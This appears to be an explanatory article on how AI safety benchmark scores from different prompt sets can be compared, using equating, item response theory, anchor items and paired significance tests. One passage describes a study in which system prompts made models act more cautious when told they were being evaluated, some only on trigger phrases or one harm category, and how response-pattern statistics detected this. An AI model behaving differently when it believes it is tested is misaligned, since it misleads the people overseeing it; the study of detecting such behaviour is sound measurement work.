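# Comparing safety interventions when the before and after scores come from different test sets

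## Why a changed test set can look like a safety gain

A safety intervention is a change meant to make an AI model safer, such as further training or a new system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message). Researchers usually judge an intervention with a benchmark. They give the model a set of prompts, score each response as safe or unsafe, and compare the share of safe responses before and after the change. This works well enough when both scores come from the same prompts, but often they don't, because people revise benchmarks, split them up and replace worn-out prompts while the models are also changing. Exam boards have had the same problem for about a century, because one year's exam is rarely exactly as hard as the previous year's, and most of the methods for dealing with it come from educational testing.

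Suppose a developer tests an old model on prompt set A and finds that 70% of its responses are safe. The developer retrains the model, tests it on a newer set B, and gets 82%, which looks like a gain of 12 percentage points. Anyone with access to both models and both sets can run the two missing tests. Say the old model scores 80% on B and the retrained model scores 73% on A.

| | Set A | Set B | B minus A |
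|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70% | 80% | +10 |
| Retrained model | 73% | 82% | +9 |
| Retrained minus old | +3 | +2 | |

The old model scores 10 points higher on B than on A, so 10 of the 12 points come from the change of test, and retraining adds the other 2 on B. The gain can also be split in the other order, with retraining adding 3 points on A and the switch to B adding the other 9. Neither split is more correct, so anyone who quotes a single figure for retraining has to say whether it applies to A's prompts or B's.

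Retraining raised the score by 3 percentage points on A and 2 on B, but these averages give no reason to think that it favoured either set. Percentages bunch up as they approach 100, so odds are more useful for comparing the gains. On A, the odds of a safe response go from 70/30, or 2.33, to 73/27, or 2.70. On B, they go from 4.00 to 4.56. Retraining therefore multiplies the odds by 1.16 on A and by 1.14 on B. If the factor had been 1.16 on both, the retrained model would have scored 82.3% on B, which rounds to the 82% it got. The averages can still hide a lot of movement on single prompts.

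### How two sets come to differ

*Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory* (Livingston, 2020) defines an item as a question, problem or task on a test. For a safety benchmark, an item here means one prompt or task together with the rule for scoring the response. A form is a particular set of items used to produce a score, so sets A and B are two forms.

Test forms can differ by chance. If a model responds safely to 75% of a large pool of prompts, and a researcher draws two separate random sets of 200, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 4 points. With sets of 40 it is nearly 10 points, as large as the whole test difference in the example. Careful construction reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Moses (2025) notes in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* that even forms built to the same specification can differ in their mean scores because each has its own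 sample of items. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used responses from 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks to test how well small subsets of items could recover overall scores. Estimates from random sets of 25 items were off by about 6 points on the overall refusal score, even after a correction fitted on other models.

More often, somebody changes the set on purpose. An item that nearly every model passes does little to distinguish between models, so there is a good case for dropping it, but dropping it lowers everyone's score. If a benchmark has 100 prompts and every model responds safely to 40 of them, a model with 70 safe responses scores 70%. Without those 40 prompts, the same model has 30 safe responses out of 60, or 50%. A developer who made the model safer in the meantime could easily report a decline.

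New prompts have a similar effect, and its direction depends on who wrote them and why. LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that keeps adding problems from programming contests, is an example from outside safety. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, reports that older models were tested on 713 or 880 of the benchmark's problems, while newer models were tested on all 1,055. According to the chapter, ability estimates from different periods are not directly comparable without adjusting for the change in the set of problems.

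A test can also become easier for a single model without any change to its wording. If the prompts leak into that model's training data, the model may produce the expected responses from memory. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* suggests comparing scores on published items with scores on items the benchmark's makers held back and treating the gap as a measure of contamination.

Switching graders between the "before" and "after" scores also creates a new form of the test, even if every prompt is the same. The eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used include some that check the response for fixed strings and others that use a language model to judge it. A polite refusal followed by half of the forbidden recipe could pass under one method and fail under the other.

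### Three explanations of a changed score

A score can move because the model changed, the form became easier or harder, or the intervention changed how particular items work, and more than one of these can happen at once. The four-cell table handles form difficulty fairly well, because the difference between the old model's two scores measures it directly. It handles changes in how particular items work much less well.

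Suppose a retrained model gives two more safe responses than the old one on a set of 100 prompts, so its score rises by 2 points. It may have improved on two borderline prompts and stayed the same on the rest. Or it may now pass twelve more prompts about weapons, the subject of its new training data, and fail ten others that it used to pass. In the second case, the size of the gain depends on how many weapons prompts the set contains, and a replacement set with twice as many would make the same intervention look far better.

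Educational testing has separate lines of research for the two problems that involve items. Equating adjusts scores from two forms of a test so that they can be used interchangeably. It goes back to the Army Alpha, an American intelligence test of the First World War whose makers assigned items to forms at random. Moses traces the linking of forms through a shared anchor test to the SAT in 1941. The other line of research studies differential item functioning (DIF), in which people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of passing an item. *Three Generations of DIF Analyses* (Zumbo, 2007) recounts how this research grew out of disputes about race and gender in high-stakes tests. *The History of Bias Assessment in Educational and Psychological Testing* (Geisinger) dates the wider study of test fairness to the early 1960s.

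For a before-and-after comparison, the two "groups" are the model before the intervention and the model after it.

### The two-parameter model

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models with separate terms for the test taker and the item. According to Livingston, its main assumption is that only one characteristic of the test taker affects the chance of passing an item. That characteristic is called ability, meaning whatever knowledge, skill or other quality the test measures.

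"Ability" is an awkward word for safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat language models as test takers, prompts as items and safe responses as correct answers, so a model's ability is its tendency to give the response the benchmark rewards. A model that refuses every request, even harmless ones, would have a very high ability on a test of refusing harmful requests.

Their analysis uses the two-parameter logistic model:

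P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, and b is the item's difficulty, meaning the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing. The item's discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability around that point. Rearranging the formula shows that the natural logarithm of the odds of passing, called the logit, equals a(θ − b). Ability and difficulty are also measured in logits. If a is the same for every item, the formula reduces to the simpler Rasch model.

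For a model with θ = 1 and an item with b = 0 and a = 1.5, the exponent is −1.5, exp(−1.5) is 0.223, and the chance of a safe response is 1/1.223, or 82%. With the same model and discrimination, an easier item with b = −1 gives 95%, and a harder one with b = 2 gives 18%. The model's expected score is therefore 89% on a test form split evenly between items at b = 0 and b = −1, and 50% on a form split evenly between items at b = 0 and b = 2, even though θ is 1 in both cases.

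A percentage correct therefore applies only to the test set that produced it, because it depends on how difficult those items are. Item response models have a separate term for ability, θ, so an estimate of θ can account for the items' difficulties if they are known. The separation is especially clear in the Rasch model, where a = 1. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* shows that when one AI model's odds of passing an item are divided by another's odds on the same item, the difficulty cancels, leaving exp(θ₁ − θ₂).

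The same arithmetic gives rough estimates for the opening example. If all the prompts within a set were equally hard and a were 1, retraining would have an effect of 0.15 logits on A and 0.13 on B, while the sets would differ in difficulty by a little over half a logit. Changing the test set would then have about four times the effect of retraining the model.

### When ability estimates carry over between forms

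A common ability scale can correct for large differences in test difficulty. In *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement*, Wright took the answers of 976 beginning law students to 48 reading items from the Law School Admission Test and put the 24 easiest items in one test and the 24 hardest in another. The students averaged 17.16 correct (72%) on the easy test and 10.38 (43%) on the hard one. On the common scale, their average abilities were 0.464 and 0.403 logits, a difference of only 0.06, while the standard deviation among students was nearly a full logit. Wright also divided each student's difference between the two ability estimates by its expected measurement error. The results had a mean of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 1.014, very close to the 0 and 1 that measurement error alone would produce.

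Wright could place all 48 difficulties on one scale before estimating anybody's ability from half of them because every student took every item. In a bare before-and-after comparison, no model has taken both sets. Suppose the only data are 70% for the old model on A and 82% for the retrained model on B, a difference of 0.67 in log-odds. Under the same simplifying assumptions as before, that difference fits a gain of 0.67 logits if the sets are equally hard, no gain if B is easier by 0.67, and a retrained model that is 0.3 logits *less* safe if B is easier by 0.97. The formula contains θ and b only as a difference, so adding the same amount to the retrained model's ability and to every difficulty in B leaves all the predictions unchanged. More prompts of the same sort will not tell these cases apart. That requires a link between the two sets, such as shared items or models that have taken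 both.

Even a common scale depends on a condition that an intervention could plausibly break. Livingston explains that scores converted in this way will be correct if test takers still respond to each item as they did when the testers estimated its properties, and calls that "a big 'if.'" Wright's students took one test on one occasion, so nothing happened in between that might have changed how they read a question, but safety training is meant to change how a model responds to certain requests.

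The evidence that the formula describes language models in general is fairly good. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* reports that the Rasch and two-parameter models fit AI benchmark data well. On safety benchmarks, the Rasch model looks too simple. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. They saw little benefit from using more than two parameters. But a formula that describes the differences among 192 models tolerably well can still be wrong for one model before and after a particular intervention.

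*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that the two-parameter model predicts that a language model with higher ability will do better on every item. If a retrained model improves on many prompts and gets worse on many others, by more than chance would explain, the two-parameter model does not fit, and a single change in θ cannot summarize the effect of retraining.

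Fonseca Rivera and colleagues deliberately produced something close to this. They wrote system prompts telling a model that it was under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, and tested the effect on 196 items from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. When the instruction applied to every item, estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69 logits. When it applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, or only to prompts containing a trigger phrase, ability rose by 0.24 to 0.35 logits, which on its own could be mistaken for a small general improvement. These narrower instructions were easier to detect from the pattern of individual responses. A statistic that measures how improbable a pattern is at the estimated ability flagged 90% of the runs aimed at one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase, at a threshold that also flags 10% of ordinary models. It flagged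 only 35% of the runs in which the instruction applied to every item, because a model that becomes more cautious on every item looks much like an ordinary model with higher ability.

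## What must hold before scores from two test sets can be compared

If the old model has taken only set A, the retrained model has taken only set B, and the sets share no prompts, the two scores cannot show how much retraining changed the model. The proof takes a few lines. Call the old model's ability θ₀ and the retrained model's ability θ₁, so the effect of retraining is θ₁ − θ₀. In the two-parameter model, the old model's responses to A depend only on aᵢ(θ₀ − bᵢ) for each item i in A, and the retrained model's responses to B depend only on aⱼ(θ₁ − bⱼ) for each item j in B. Now choose any number c, and add it both to θ₁ and to the difficulty of every item in B:

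aⱼ((θ₁ + c) − (bⱼ + c)) = aⱼ(θ₁ − bⱼ)

Every response probability in B stays the same and nothing in A changes, but the effect of retraining is now θ₁ − θ₀ + c. Since c can be any number, the same data fit every possible effect equally well. Statisticians call such an effect unidentified.

Software will usually return a number even when the scores are not comparable, which can hide the problem. Leôncio Netto warns in *Advances in test equating* that item parameters from separately fitted test forms lie on different scales and are not comparable. An analyst who sets the average difficulty of each set to zero will get a definite value for θ₁ − θ₀, but only by assuming that A and B are equally hard.

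Any real link between the test sets removes the freedom to choose c. Suppose the old model also takes B. Its responses to B's items depend on θ₀ − bⱼ, so if we add c to the difficulties in B, we must also add c to θ₀ to keep the probabilities the same, and θ₁ − θ₀ does not change. In theory, a single item that both models have taken is also enough.

The problem arises even without item response theory. San Martín and González (2022), in *A Critical View on the NEAT Equating Design*, reach a similar result from probability theory alone, by examining what can be inferred about a group's scores on a test form it never took. For a single model, nothing can be inferred, so the old model's score on B could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If the retrained model scores 82% on B, retraining could have lowered the score by as much as 18 points or raised it by as much as 82.

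### The requirements for equating

Equating is the strictest way of linking two forms. The usual list of requirements comes from Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*:

- Both forms measure the same construct, meaning the same underlying trait.
- Both forms are equally reliable, so their scores contain the same amount of measurement error.
- The conversion is symmetric: converting a score from A to B and back again returns the original score.
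- The conversion is equitable: at every level of ability, a test taker has no reason to prefer one form to the other.
- The conversion is population invariant: it comes out the same whichever group of test takers supplies the data.

According to *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, another account credits four of the five to the psychometrician Frederic Lord, all except equal reliability.

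Ordinary regression fails the symmetry requirement because converting a score from A to B and back does not return the original score. If scores on A and B have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8, regression predicts that a model 10 points above average on A will be 8 points above average on B. Using regression to predict A from that B score gives 6.4 points above average, not 10.

Moses adds that reliability should be high as well as equal, and that both forms need the same measurement conditions, such as instructions, timing and scoring. For language models, those conditions include easily overlooked settings, such as whether the model reasons before answering. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the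 model's behavior looked the same as that of a model trained only on correct advice until more than three-quarters of the training data was harmful. With reasoning off, its behavior got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A developer who switched reasoning on between the "before" and "after" tests could therefore miss real damage.

Population invariance is probably the hardest requirement for a before-and-after comparison to meet. Moses gives the example of the tables used in American college admissions to convert between ACT and SAT scores. The conversion differs for men and women, in large part because mathematics made up 25% of the ACT score and 50% of the SAT score. Suppose a quarter of A's prompts and half of B's concern weapons. A conversion worked out from ordinary models would be wrong for a model that has just had extra training on refusing weapons requests, which is the model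 the developer wants to measure.

### Lord's argument and the replies to it

Lord interpreted equity strictly and showed that test makers can almost never achieve it. Suppose a model gives safe responses to 75% of prompts like those in either form, but one form has 40 prompts and the other has 200. A customer will accept the model only if it scores at least 80%. The model has about a 30% chance of passing on the short form and a 6% chance on the long one, so its developer should prefer the short form. The forms are equally hard, so correcting for difficulty doesn't remove this advantage. Pulling the short form's scores toward 75% would bring the chances closer for this model, but it would also lower the scores of a model whose true rate of safe responses is 95%.

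Lord's definition requires a single conversion that makes the whole distribution of converted scores match the distribution of scores on the other form at every level of ability. *First-order and Second-order Equity in Equating* (Brennan, 2010) explains that Lord showed this is possible for scores with measurement error only if the two forms are indistinguishable. Indistinguishable forms don't need a conversion, so equating under this definition is either impossible or unnecessary.

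One response is to set a weaker requirement. First-order equity requires only that the average converted score be right at each level of ability, and second-order equity requires the same of the variance. Brennan shows that a straight-line conversion between observed scores achieves first-order equity if the forms are equally reliable. Second-order equity also holds if the error variance is the same at every level of ability. Curved conversions, including those from item response theory, generally achieve neither kind of equity exactly, but tend to come closer as reliability rises. Correct averages are mostly sufficient for a claim about an intervention's average effect. For a pass mark, like the customer's 80%, the variance matters too.

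van der Linden (2019), in *Lord’s Equity Theorem Revisited*, found an incorrect statistical assumption in Lord's proof. The theorem survives, because it follows from the fact that test scores come in whole steps. But van der Linden also shows that relaxing the problem gives the opposite result: two forms that measure the same ability can always be equated, even if they differ in reliability or length. Dorans (2013) had earlier defended the requirements that van der Linden wanted to drop, on the grounds that they are useful in practice and testable. Both sides keep the demand that the forms measure the same thing, and that is the demand a revised safety benchmark is most likely to fail.

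Weaker links are still useful if they are described correctly. A concordance aligns scores from two tests with similar but not identical specifications, as the ACT and SAT tables do. It makes the scores comparable for the group that supplied the data, but perhaps not for anyone else. Moses points out that even two columns of random numbers can be aligned this way, so a conversion table is not evidence that the tests have anything in common. Dorans and a colleague proposed a minimum correlation of 0.866 for concordances, because at that level knowing one score halves the uncertainty in predicting the other (1 − √(1 − 0.866²) = 0.5).

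### Four ways to collect the data

Exam boards can randomly assign test forms to thousands of students, but a before-and-after comparison has only two versions of a model to test. Some of the standard designs therefore need adapting.

| Design | What it identifies | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Both models take both sets | The effect on A and the effect on B | The old model, the grader and the settings are still the same, and no prompts have leaked |
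| Random assignment of items to sets | The average effect over the whole pool of items | The assignment was random, and scoring was the same for both sets |
| Shared anchor items | The effect on the anchors | The effect on the other items is the same |
| Common models | How much easier B is than A for those models | B is easier by the same amount for the models under study |

The safest choice is to run both models on both sets, though a developer who cares only about B needs just one extra run, of the old model on B. In the opening example, the old model scores 80% on B and the retrained model scores 82%. Measuring this 2-point effect requires no linking and no statistical model of the items. Running the retrained model on A as well shows whether the effect depends on the test set. Moses lists fatigue, learning and order effects as the drawbacks of giving people both forms of a test, but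 a model avoids them if it gets each prompt in a fresh conversation.

The main risk in re-running the baseline is that the old model may have changed since it was first tested. Kaplan describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name in the provider's API. The balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. It therefore makes sense to re-run the old model on A as well. Some variation is normal because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, but a drop from 70% to 62% probably means that the model, the grader or the settings have changed.

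Using one grader for every run also helps. Kaplan argues that a grader's biases cancel out of a before-and-after comparison if they stay the same, unless the change in behavior falls entirely within the grader's blind spots. For example, a grader that always mistakes polite compliance for refusal would miss a model's move from blunt to polite compliance, or score it as an improvement.

Random assignment of prompts makes scores comparable even if the two sets share no items and no model has taken both. If a developer randomly splits a pool of 400 prompts into two sets of 200, the sets have the same expected difficulty, and the difference in scores is an unbiased estimate of the intervention's average effect over the pool. This holds even if the intervention affects some prompts far more than others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, notes that analysts can compare two models'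 published scores this way when each model took a different random subset of the questions. The method fails if B contains newly written prompts, or prompts chosen because the old model failed them.

Anchor items, which appear in both test sets, are a common solution in educational testing, but they require more to be taken on trust. In the Rasch model, the log-odds of the original and retrained models on an anchor differ by exactly θ₁ − θ₀, so the anchors measure the effect of retraining, and the rest of the score difference comes from the test. If the retraining data included prompts very similar to the anchors, and this raised the log-odds on the anchors by an extra 0.3, the estimated effect would be 0.3 logits too high for the other prompts, and test set B would look 0.3 logits harder than it is.

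With only two models, prompts that appear in only one set add nothing to the estimate of θ₁ − θ₀ unless their difficulties are already known from other models' results. Each of these prompts adds one result and one unknown difficulty. Two sets of 200 prompts with 20 in common therefore give about as much information on θ₁ − θ₀ as a 20-prompt test.

Exam boards have thousands of students per form, so their estimates are precise, but they still depend on an assumption. The usual one, as San Martín and González state it, is that among students with the same anchor score, those who took one form would have done as well on the other form as the students who actually took it. No data from the design can refute this. San Martín and González also show that conditioning on an anchor score cannot narrow the assumption-free bounds for both forms at once. Holland, von Davier and colleagues (2006), in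 *Testing the Untestable Assumptions of the Chain and Poststratification Equating Methods*, similarly point out that two standard ways of using anchors both rest on untestable assumptions, so it is difficult to say which is more correct.

An anchor question can become unreliable even if its wording never changes. In *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, Kolen describes a question about acid rain from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a long-running survey of American students. The question appeared in four science assessments between 1978 and 1988 and became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because students had become better at science.

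Common models, which have taken both test sets, can link the sets in place of the shared items used in an anchor design. Suppose several other models have taken both sets, and their log-odds of a safe response are on average 0.54 higher on B. The retrained model's score on B is 0.67 logits higher than the old model's score on A, so subtracting 0.54 leaves an estimated effect of 0.13 logits. This estimate is right only if B is also 0.54 logits easier for the models under study, which is the population invariance condition again. Close relatives of the old model, such as other versions from the same developer, are probably a better guide than a mixed collection, and the old model itself is the best common model.

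### When the old model or the old prompts are gone

If the old model has been retired but its results on test set A are still available, the developer can measure the intervention's effect on A by running the retrained model on it with the original grader. If A has leaked into the new training data, the retrained model's score may be too high. The next best option is then to run the same models on both test sets, using models that predate the leak.

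Without those either, the developer could try using other information about the models in place of an anchor. Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková (2026), in *Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating*, study this approach for exams, where the extra information might be school grades or scores on another test. It assumes that students with the same background information would have the same distribution of scores on a given form, whichever group they belong to. In their simulations, equated scores were biased when the other test also came in two forms of different difficulty, and equating that test first reduced the bias. A developer using scores from a second safety benchmark would have to check that it hadn't changed too.

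If no link between the test sets survives, we can still calculate how much easier B would have to be to account for the whole gain. Let G be the observed gain and D the amount by which B is easier than A, both in logits (log-odds). If all prompts discriminate equally and the prompts within each set are equally hard, as the opening example assumes, the effect of retraining is G − D. In that example G is 0.67, so B would have to be 0.67 logits easier than A for retraining to have had no effect. The old model would then score 82% on B, 12 points more than it scored on A.

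Whether that is plausible depends on outside evidence. The figure is not extreme. By the same rough calculation, the easy and hard halves of Wright's law school test differed by about 1.2 logits, though Wright had made them as different as possible. If similar revisions of the benchmark had made it between 0.3 and 0.6 logits easier, the effect of retraining would be between 0.07 and 0.37 logits, or roughly 1 to 6 points on B. If they had sometimes made it 0.8 logits easier, even the direction of the effect would be uncertain.

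With sampling error, a smaller difference in difficulty between the sets could explain the gain. With 200 randomly drawn prompts in each set, the standard error of G is about 0.24 logits, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.20 to 1.14. If B were only 0.2 logits easier, or about 4 percentage points for the old model, the interval for the effect would include zero.

### How much precision the same prompts buy

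Using the same prompts twice also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a model scores 80% before an intervention and 84% after it, on 100 prompts each time. If the two sets are separate random draws from one pool, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.84 × 0.16/100) = 0.054

or 5.4 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 4-point gain runs from about −7 to +15.

Now suppose both scores come from the same 100 prompts, and the two models differ on only 10 of them, with 7 gains and 3 losses. The standard error depends on those 10 answers:

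√(7 + 3 − (7 − 3)²/100)/100 = 0.031

or 3.1 points, which narrows the interval to about −2 to +10. At these rates, a 4-point gain would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance with about 240 shared prompts, against about 710 prompts in each of two separate sets.

Pairing the answers improves precision because the models' answers tend to agree. If the answers were unrelated, the models would differ on about 30 of the 100 prompts, and the standard error would return to 5.4 points even with pairing. Retraining that improves some responses and worsens many others therefore makes the average effect harder to measure, even on identical prompts.

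McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the items on which the two results differ. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains that pairs on which both measurements agree carry no information about a difference between them. When few items differ, an exact calculation is better than the usual approximation, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, uses the exact version when fewer than 25 differ. With 10 differing items, the exact two-sided p-value is 0.34 for 7 gains and 3 losses, and 0.11 for 8 gains and 2 losses. At least 9 of the 10 must be gains for it to fall below 0.05.

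Asking each question several times and averaging the scores can reduce noise as much as pairing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates noise due to a model's varying answers to one question from noise due to the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, a model that scores about 50% needs a lead of 11 points for significance in an unpaired comparison. Either pairing or averaging lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging removes only the noise in the answers, so it cannot correct for a set of questions that happens to be easy.

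Pairing helps less when the models have less in common. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions. Pairing cut the standard error from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but 5 of the 15 differences between models were significant with or without it. Only 3 of them remained significant after a correction for making 15 comparisons at once. The same correction matters when a developer tries several interventions and reports the best one.

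The standard error also needs adjusting when prompts are related. If a benchmark contains six rewordings of each of 100 requests, its 600 prompts may provide little more information than 100 would. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark. Kaplan, whose tests use six rewordings of most questions, treats each original question as the unit of analysis.

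Kaplan also compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model, which should differ only by noise, and reports how large a change a test could miss. The second figure is useful whenever a developer reports that an intervention did no harm. In the example with 100 shared prompts, the data cannot rule out a 2-point decline in safety.

Greater precision doesn't correct for a difference in difficulty between the sets. With 10,000 prompts in each set, the 12-point gain from the opening example would have a standard error of only 0.6 points, but 10 of the 12 points would still come from the change of test set.

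## How two test sets are put on one scale, and how accurate the result is

To link two test sets with item response theory, an analyst needs responses from a panel of models, because one model's answers cannot show how difficult each item is. If one panel has taken set A and another has taken set B, the analyst usually fits each set separately, giving each panel an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 0.6 on set B's scale then means 0.6 standard deviations above the average of the panel that took B. It matches 0.6 on set A's scale only if the two panels have the same average ability and spread.

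The two scales differ only in where zero falls and how large a unit is, so a straight line converts one to the other:

θ_old = s × θ_new + k

Each difficulty b converts with the same slope s and intercept k as the ability θ, and each discrimination a becomes a/s. This leaves a(θ − b) unchanged, so the conversion does not change any prediction about how a model will respond. The remaining step is to estimate s and k.

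### Matching the difficulties of shared items

Mean linking is the simplest method. It takes s to be 1 and sets k to the difference between the anchor items' average difficulty on the old scale and their average on the new one. Mean-sigma linking matches the standard deviations as well:

s = SD(b_old) / SD(b_new)

k = mean(b_old) − s × mean(b_new)

Suppose three anchors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the old scale, and −0.4, 0.1 and 0.6 on the new one. They are twice as spread out on the old scale, so the slope is 2. Their averages are 0 and 0.1, so the intercept is 0 − 2 × 0.1 = −0.2.

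Suppose the old model has an ability of 0.8 on the old scale and the retrained model has an ability of 0.6 on the new one. The retrained model's ability converts to 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0 on the old scale, so retraining produced a gain of 0.2. Comparing the two numbers without converting them would show a loss of 0.2. Mean linking would show an even larger loss of 0.3, because it subtracts 0.1 from the new ability to move the zero point but does not change the unit.

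The slope and intercept also show that, on the old scale, the panel of models that took B has an average ability of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 2. The retrained model looked worse only because its ability was expressed relative to a much more varied group.

Three anchors are far too few in practice. If the hardest anchor had been estimated at 0.7 on the new scale instead of 0.6, the slope would be 1.82, the intercept −0.24, and the gain only 0.05.

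### Matching curves, or fitting everything at once

Mean-sigma linking also gives every anchor's estimated difficulty the same weight, however imprecise the estimate. If 99% of models pass an item in one panel and 99.5% pass it in another, the pass rates differ by half a percentage point, but the log-odds differ by 0.7, which could easily distort the link. This is a concern for safety benchmarks, which include some items that nearly every model passes.

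Characteristic-curve methods avoid the problem by comparing chances of passing. An item's characteristic curve is its chance of a pass plotted against ability. The analyst looks for the s and k that bring the converted new-scale curves as close as possible to the old-scale ones, over a range of abilities. The two standard versions measure closeness differently:

- Haebara: for each ability, square the gap between the old and new curves of each anchor, then add up the squares.
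- Stocking–Lord: for each ability, add up the anchors' curves on each scale, then square the gap between the two totals.

Suppose that at some ability one anchor's new curve is 0.05 too high and another's is 0.05 too low. The Haebara sum grows by 0.005, but the Stocking–Lord sum doesn't change because the two errors cancel in the total. That is fine if the analyst cares only about total scores, but it makes Stocking–Lord less sensitive to anchors that have moved in opposite directions.

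Joint calibration makes the conversion unnecessary. The analyst puts all the responses into one table, leaves blanks where a model didn't take an item, and estimates every ability and item parameter together. Each anchor has a single difficulty, so there is only one scale. This makes good use of the data, but it hides any change in an anchor's difficulty by averaging the old and new values. With separate calibrations, an analyst can plot the anchors' old difficulties against their new ones and see whether any have become much easier.

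### Converting total scores directly

Older methods use only total scores. Suppose one group of models averages 60 on set A (standard deviation 10) and 12 on a short anchor test (standard deviation 2). A second group averages 70 on set B (standard deviation 8) and 13 on the anchor test (standard deviation 2). The task is to find the score on B that corresponds to 70 on A.

Chained linear equating converts a score on A to a score on the anchor test, then converts that to a score on B. In the first group, 70 on A is one standard deviation above average, which corresponds to 14 on the anchor test. In the second group, 14 on the anchor test is half a standard deviation above average, which corresponds to 74 on B.

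Tucker equating instead estimates how a combined group would have done on each set, using the regression of set scores on anchor scores. If set and anchor scores correlate at 0.8 in both groups and the combined group is an equal mix, its estimated averages are 62 on A and 68.4 on B, and a score of 70 on A corresponds to 74.8 on B. With a perfect correlation, both methods would give 74. An anchor test contains measurement error, so regression on it accounts for only part of the difference in ability between the groups. Some of the remaining difference makes set B look easier than it is.

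A straight-line conversion works badly if one set is easier mainly for weak models or mainly for strong ones. Equipercentile equating allows for a curve by matching scores with the same percentile rank. If 30% of a group that took both sets scores 65 or less on A, and 30% scores 72 or less on B, then 65 on A corresponds to 72 on B. When different groups took the two sets, the analyst can either chain two such conversions through the anchor test or use frequency estimation, which applies Tucker's reasoning to the whole distribution of scores.

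Scores come in whole steps, so percentile ranks on the two tests rarely match exactly. Kernel equating replaces each step with a small smooth curve before matching the percentile ranks. Vařejková and colleagues describe five stages: smoothing the raw score frequencies, estimating the score distributions in the target group, making those distributions continuous, equating them, and evaluating the result. Mean, linear and equipercentile equating are special cases of kernel equating.

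Every method in this group needs a distribution of scores. An old model and its retrained version provide only one score each, so a developer would have to test a panel of other models on each test set before using any of these methods.

### How linking error enters the result

The estimated link has its own error, which belongs in the standard error of the final comparison. For mean linking, the calculation is simple. Suppose there are 20 anchors, and the difference between their old and new difficulties varies from anchor to anchor with a standard deviation of 0.4 logits. The standard error of the link is 0.4/√20, or 0.09. If the old and retrained models each take 200 prompts and pass about 75% of them, each ability estimate has a standard error of about 0.16. Treating the three errors as independent, the standard error of the change is

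√(0.16² + 0.16² + 0.09²) = 0.24

With test sets of this size, the link adds little to the standard error, which would be 0.23 without it. But with 20,000 prompts in each set and the same 20 anchors, the standard error would still be 0.09, nearly all of it from the link. The 95% confidence interval would then extend 0.18 logits either way, more than the 0.13-logit effect of retraining on set B in the opening example.

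Mean-sigma linking adds error in the slope, which affects scores most for models far from the anchors' average difficulty. The slope also rescales the uncertainty in the ability estimate. In the worked example, a standard error of 0.15 on the new scale becomes 0.30 on the old one, so the gain of 0.2 could easily be noise even if the link were perfect.

The standard error does not include systematic error, or bias. Vařejková and colleagues combine the two in the root mean squared error, √(bias² + standard error²). If the retraining data made every anchor 0.3 logits easier, the bias would be 0.3, and the typical error in the example with 200 prompts would rise from 0.24 to 0.38. The reported standard error would still be 0.24, because an equal shift in every anchor leaves the spread among them unchanged.

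Vařejková and colleagues cite an exam-board rule that a difference between two conversions matters once it exceeds half a reported score point. Half a point is about 0.03 logits for a safety score reported in whole percentages at a pass rate near 75%. The standard error of the 20-anchor link is three times as large.

### Tests with a known answer

Links are hard to check in ordinary use because nobody knows the right conversion, so researchers build cases where they do know it. Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, compared 69 techniques on real answers to 1,000 high-stakes exams from two Cambridge exam boards. They point out that the evidence for new methods usually comes from simulated data or from one or two real datasets.

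Each exam had at least 5,000 candidates. Benton and Carroll divided its questions into two forms with some shared anchor items. Every candidate had answered every question, so they could find the right conversion between the forms by equipercentile equating on the full data. They then drew one sample of candidates for each form, kept only the sample's answers to that form, and checked how closely each technique recovered the full-data conversion.

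They varied the sample size from 50 to 2,000 per form, the share of anchors in each form from 18% to 40%, and the difference in ability between the groups. To create the largest difference, they put candidates who had passed one question of medium difficulty in one group and those who had failed it in the other. This separated the groups by about 0.8 standard deviations on average. A half-random split reduced the difference to 0.4, and a fully random split removed it. Together, the combinations made 60 scenarios.

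The table shows the average error, as a percentage of the maximum mark, of the most accurate technique when anchors made up 25% of each form.

| Candidates per form | Large ability difference | Medium difference | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.86 | 2.55 | 2.08 |
| 100 | 2.47 | 2.07 | 1.65 |
| 500 | 1.73 | 1.18 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 1.51 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 2,000 | 1.40 | 0.81 | 0.44 |

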